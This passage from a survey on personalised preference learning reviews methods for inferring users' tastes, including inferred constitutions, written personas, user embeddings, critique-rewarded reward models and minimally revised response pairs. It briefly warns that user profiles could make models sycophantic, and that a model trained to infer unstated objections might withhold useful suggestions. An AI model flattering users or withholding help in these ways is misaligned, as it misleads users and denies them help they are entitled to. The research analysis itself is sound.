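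The instructions told GPT-4 Turbo not to answer any part of the request in the criterion, but that rule doesn't prevent this kind of leak. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, Llama 405B could write plausible personas for the rejected responses too, which shows how easy it is to justify either outcome. Researchers could measure the leak by reversing some votes at random before GPT-4 Turbo writes the criteria. If the reward model predicted the reversed votes just as well, its accuracy would not be evidence of why people voted as they did.

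The criteria written without the vote can't leak it, and they helped much less. The trained reward model gained 0.9 points, or nine votes in 1,000. GPT-4 Turbo gained 5.1 points, but it had judged the responses more carefully when writing the criteria than it did in the test. The same was true of its profile labels.

### Principles that have to predict other choices

A reason written after a choice is more believable if it also predicts choices that its writer hasn't seen. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, built a method around this idea. In constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic, a model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from the judgements to the list. They look for a constitution $c$ of at most $n$ principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the recorded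 choices as possible:

$$\max_{|c|\le n}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat p_i(c) = p_i\big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the recorded choice on pair $i$, $\hat p_i(c)$ is the model's choice when it follows the constitution, and the sum counts the matches among $N$ pairs. Trying every possible list would be hopeless, so the method takes a shortcut:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes several principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
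2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the first response, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. The method drops principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect verdicts and keeps the top $n$.

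In the best test, the team reversed human judgements from AlpacaEval, so that the response people liked less counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of these reversed labels by default. Given principles inferred from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 other pairs. When the team repeated the test with 324 pairs in each set, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles therefore contained information about the labels, and GPT-4o could follow them even when they contradicted its default judgements. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles.

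On the original labels, the principles made almost no difference, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the annotators' choices. When Findeis and colleagues skipped testing the principles against the data and filtering them, agreement fell on all four datasets they tried, and on the reversed labels it was no better than chance.

The evidence for individual users is much weaker. The team wrote three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each list helped a model reproduce its own user's choices but not the other user's. The team had too few choices to hold any back, so it tested each list on the same choices that produced it. A principle whose predictions were random would match at least eight of nine choices about 2% of the time, so a search through 100 useless principles would turn up about two that seemed to describe the user very well.

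Some of the inferred principles are ones hardly anybody would write down. On both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses matched 57–58% of the choices. The annotators may have wanted more information, which came with extra length. As with *OpenRubrics*, a good fit to the choices doesn't establish the reason for them, and Findeis and colleagues add that several different constitutions may fit equally well.

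This makes the method useful for finding faults in a dataset, because a developer can read the list and delete a bad principle. It is riskier as an automatic source of stated preferences, because a developer who put that principle into system messages without reading it would be telling the model to pad its answers.

### Personas for real users

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested inferred profiles on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and about 720 participants in PRISM, each with at least five preference pairs. They limited the benchmark to requests where personal taste seemed likely to matter and to pairs on which five model judges disagreed. These filters make the test hard, and accuracy is low throughout.

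In SynthesizeMe, a language model guesses which response a user preferred in each of several past choices, and why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices held back for checking. The model then writes a persona from these explanations. A similar search selects a few past choices to include with the persona as examples.

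The examples helped the largest model more than the persona did. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 56.7% without any information about the user, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with the examples alone. Adding the persona to the examples left accuracy at 62.0%. A summary drops details, and a capable model seems to have done better with the choices themselves. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B benefited from personas when it used instructions for writing them developed with the 70B model. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with the persona and to 61.6% with examples as well. Each figure has a margin of about 4 points either way.

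Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with the sentence or two that each PRISM participant had written about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o mini judged whether a persona strongly matched a statement. Personas from the 70B model matched their own participant's statement in 56.1% of cases and a random other participant's statement in about 46%. Most of these personas, or most of the statements, must therefore be general enough to fit many people.

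Past choices were still a better guide than demographics. On PRISM, the 70B judge scored 53.9% with the participant's demographic details and 57.8% with examples of their choices. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional choice, up to the 15 that the team tested. Accuracy rose much faster in the test with invented users, as one would expect if each real choice reveals less.

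SynthesizeMe didn't always help stronger models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, it raised accuracy on PRISM from 56.5% to 57.8% but lowered accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 68.1% to 66.4%. The Chatbot Arena data are public, so Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google may have trained Gemini on them.

### Numbers instead of words

A reward model can use an embedding, a list of numbers, in place of a readable description of the user. In variational preference learning, one network computes this embedding, $e_u$, from several of the user's choices. The reward model takes $e_u$ as an extra input, so the reward $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,e_u)$. Training determines what the numbers in the embedding mean.

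The Pluralistic Alignment Framework, or PAL, describes each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences. A simplified version for the population in which 60% prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 6 would need only one number per user, the weight $w$ on the majority's tastes. The reward difference between A and B is then

$$3w - 6(1-w) = 9w - 6.$$

For a new user, $w$ is 0.6 and the difference is −0.6, which is the average over the population. If the user picks A once, Bayes' rule raises $w$ to 0.998 and the difference becomes almost +3. A single choice is enough here because there are only two groups and they disagree strongly.

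Ryan and colleagues compared both methods with written personas on the same users. They also included Group Preference Optimization, which predicts new choices from numerical encodings of earlier ones. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | What it has about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Nothing | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Model judge with SynthesizeMe | Persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
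| Group Preference Optimization | Encoded past choices | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Variational preference learning | Embedding | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | Mixture of typical preferences | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary reward model | Nothing | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with SynthesizeMe | Persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

Whether written or numerical preferences worked better depended on the dataset and the model. The written version was ahead on Chatbot Arena, and variational preference learning was ahead on PRISM. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, however, PAL beat the written version on Chatbot Arena, 60.6% to 54.8%.

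More surprisingly, an ordinary reward model with no information about who was choosing beat every personalised method that didn't build on it. Adding personas and examples to this model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ordinary model trained on all the available pairs from both datasets, including many that the benchmark had filtered out. Dropping pairs on which model judges agreed probably also lowered the scores of the model judges in the table. Still, much of what looks like individual taste in these datasets may be shared by many users, and a model can learn shared taste from enough ordinary pairs.

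Written profiles have practical advantages even where they are no more accurate. A user can read and correct one, which is impossible with a list of numbers. A developer can also move it to another model. For example, prompts that SynthesizeMe produced with a 3-billion-parameter model improved the predictions of GPT-4o mini. Ryan and colleagues warn that written and numerical profiles could both make a model more sycophantic, because information about a user's tastes also indicates what the user would like to hear.

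### Reasons that the model has to produce

Researchers can also add reasons to the training data one pair at a time. Balepur and colleagues put an inferred persona into the model's input, which taught the model to adapt to personas. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write the reason, and they check it against people's written comments.

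Some reward models read two responses, write a critique of both and pick the better one. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model will often be right by luck or for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with comments that people had written on the same responses in HelpSteer3. Even when the verdict was correct, the critique failed to match the human comments 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model.

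They therefore added a bonus for a matching critique:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format},\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong},\\ 1+\lambda m & \text{if the verdict is right.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus, and $m$ is 1 if the model's critique matches the human critique and 0 if it doesn't. To check for a match, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points of both critiques. If $a$ is the share of the model's points that also appear in the human critique, and $b$ is the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's, the critiques match when $2ab/(a+b)$ is above 0.5.

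This formula discourages a model from listing every fault it can think of. Suppose a person made two points and the model makes four, including both of them. Then $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 1 and the score is 0.67, so the model gets the bonus. If it makes eight points, including the same two, $a$ falls to 0.25 and the score to 0.4, so it gets no bonus. Most preference datasets have no human comments, so the team trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without them. They kept updating this second model during training because the critiques it assessed kept changing.

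Removing the bonus lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven test sets, and the average fell from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't agree with the seven scores it lists.) The team then used each version to train a language model. Answers from the model trained with the bonus version won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four model judges. The bonus made each training step about 26% slower.

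Some of the critiques labeled "flawed" may be reasonable, because a critique that raises a different but equally sound point fails to match. The method also doesn't help with conflicting tastes. The reward model's input still contains nothing about the user, so the model learns to give better reasons for a single set of preferences.

### Pairs that differ in little else

A choice between two very different responses is hard to learn from. If the chosen version of a string function has an explanation, a friendlier tone and one fewer bug, any of these could be the reason it was chosen. If the explanation is the only difference, the reason is clear even though nobody has stated it.

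D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, produce such pairs by editing. The model they want to improve answers a request, and GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. They use the original as the rejected response and the revision as the chosen one. In one example, the model miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision changes the count from two to three while keeping the outline of the answer.

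A revision by a stronger model might help just because the stronger model wrote it. To check, the team made a second dataset from the same 32,000 requests, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. The two responses in each pair shared 24% of their words on average, compared with 43% in the revision dataset. In a third dataset, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers by the original model.

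The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each dataset with DPO and with their own method, APO-zero. DPO only widens the gap between the scores of the two responses, so the probability of the chosen response can fall as long as that of the rejected one falls further. APO-zero raises one and lowers the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $s_\theta$ is the same score as in DPO. The table shows the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, for the best of 18 saved versions of each model and for their average.

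| Training pairs | Method | Best version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| Revisions | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 |
| Written from scratch by GPT-4 Turbo | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 |
| Written from scratch by GPT-4 Turbo | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 |
| Two of the model's own answers | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Two of the model's own answers | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 |

With either method, the revisions did much better than answers written from scratch, although the same strong model wrote both. This is good evidence that large irrelevant differences between responses do harm. The case for revising answers rather than picking between the model's own is weaker because it depends on the training method, and with DPO the revisions did worse. On a later version of the benchmark, the best model trained on revisions gained 5.95 points and the best one trained on its own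 answers gained 5.35. On AlpacaEval, the model's own answers led to the larger gain. The best models' scores are also inflated, because each model was chosen from 18 versions by its score on the test itself.

Somebody still has to decide what to revise. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wrote a preference into GPT-4 Turbo's instructions but left it out of the input of the model they trained. That works for clarity and correctness, which nearly everyone wants, but for tastes that differ between users, the developer would still have to put the instruction in the training input. Revising responses and stating preferences could work well together, since a small difference between responses would make it easier for the model to learn what a stated preference refers to.

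### Wishes that users leave unspoken

Users who do state a preference may leave out the wish behind it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, describe someone who isn't comfortable sharing their real-time location and asks how to keep their family updated. An app that sends a location pin on arrival fits that stated preference, but it also builds a record of the person's movements, which someone who cares about privacy may not want.

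Their DeepPref dataset contains 3,000 preferences of this kind, each with an open-ended request. Language models playing several experts reasoned about each request, and another model criticised and scored every step. The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small model from 2024, on the best of this reasoning. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to write similar criticisms.

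They tested it on 300 DeepPref requests and on PrefEval, a 2025 benchmark of how well models follow users' stated preferences. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge whether each answer followed the stated preference and whether it addressed a deeper wish.

| Method | DeepPref, stated | DeepPref, deeper | PrefEval, stated | PrefEval, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or training | 23.0% | 6.7% | 37.5% | 10.7% |
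| Prompt to reason step by step | 59.7% | 49.3% | 62.5% | 61.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.3% | 75.0% | 66.9% | 58.0% |
| Full method | 84.7% | 76.3% | 68.8% | 62.5% |

Prompting the model to reason first improved its handling of deeper wishes the most on both tests. The untrained model could evidently infer many of these wishes but rarely did so unprompted. Supervised fine-tuning supplied most of the remaining gain on DeepPref, where the full method led by 1.3 points, or four answers. On PrefEval, the full method beat the step-by-step prompt on deeper wishes by 0.9 points. The percentages in that column are consistent with a sample of 112 requests, in which case the lead is a single answer.

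No user confirmed that the deeper wishes were real. The person who rejected real-time tracking might be happy with a location pin sent on arrival, and a model trained to look for a hidden objection could withhold that suggestion even if it were the most useful one. The judge also counted an answer as addressing a deeper wish if it offered innovative ideas beyond the request, though some users would find such ideas tiresome. Even after full training, the judge found potentially misleading suggestions in 32% of the answers on DeepPref.

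These tests don't measure how much worse a model does when a preference is left unstated, because the model's input included the stated preference every time. The closest measurement comes from Pitis and colleagues, whose inferred profiles were 17 points less accurate than the original ones after two choices and 4 points less after 32.

People also reveal their preferences gradually as they talk. Li and colleagues had human raters score, from 1 to 5, how well five versions of a model suited a user over a ten-turn conversation. All five started between 2.0 and 2.4. By the fourth turn, four of them had reached at least 3.8, including one that was only prompted to reason step by step. Those four averaged between 3.68 and 3.92 over the whole conversation, with the full method highest. The improvement therefore came much more from what the user had said by then than from the training method. Every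 turn's score is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with only five ratings per turn, so the order of the four methods could easily be chance.
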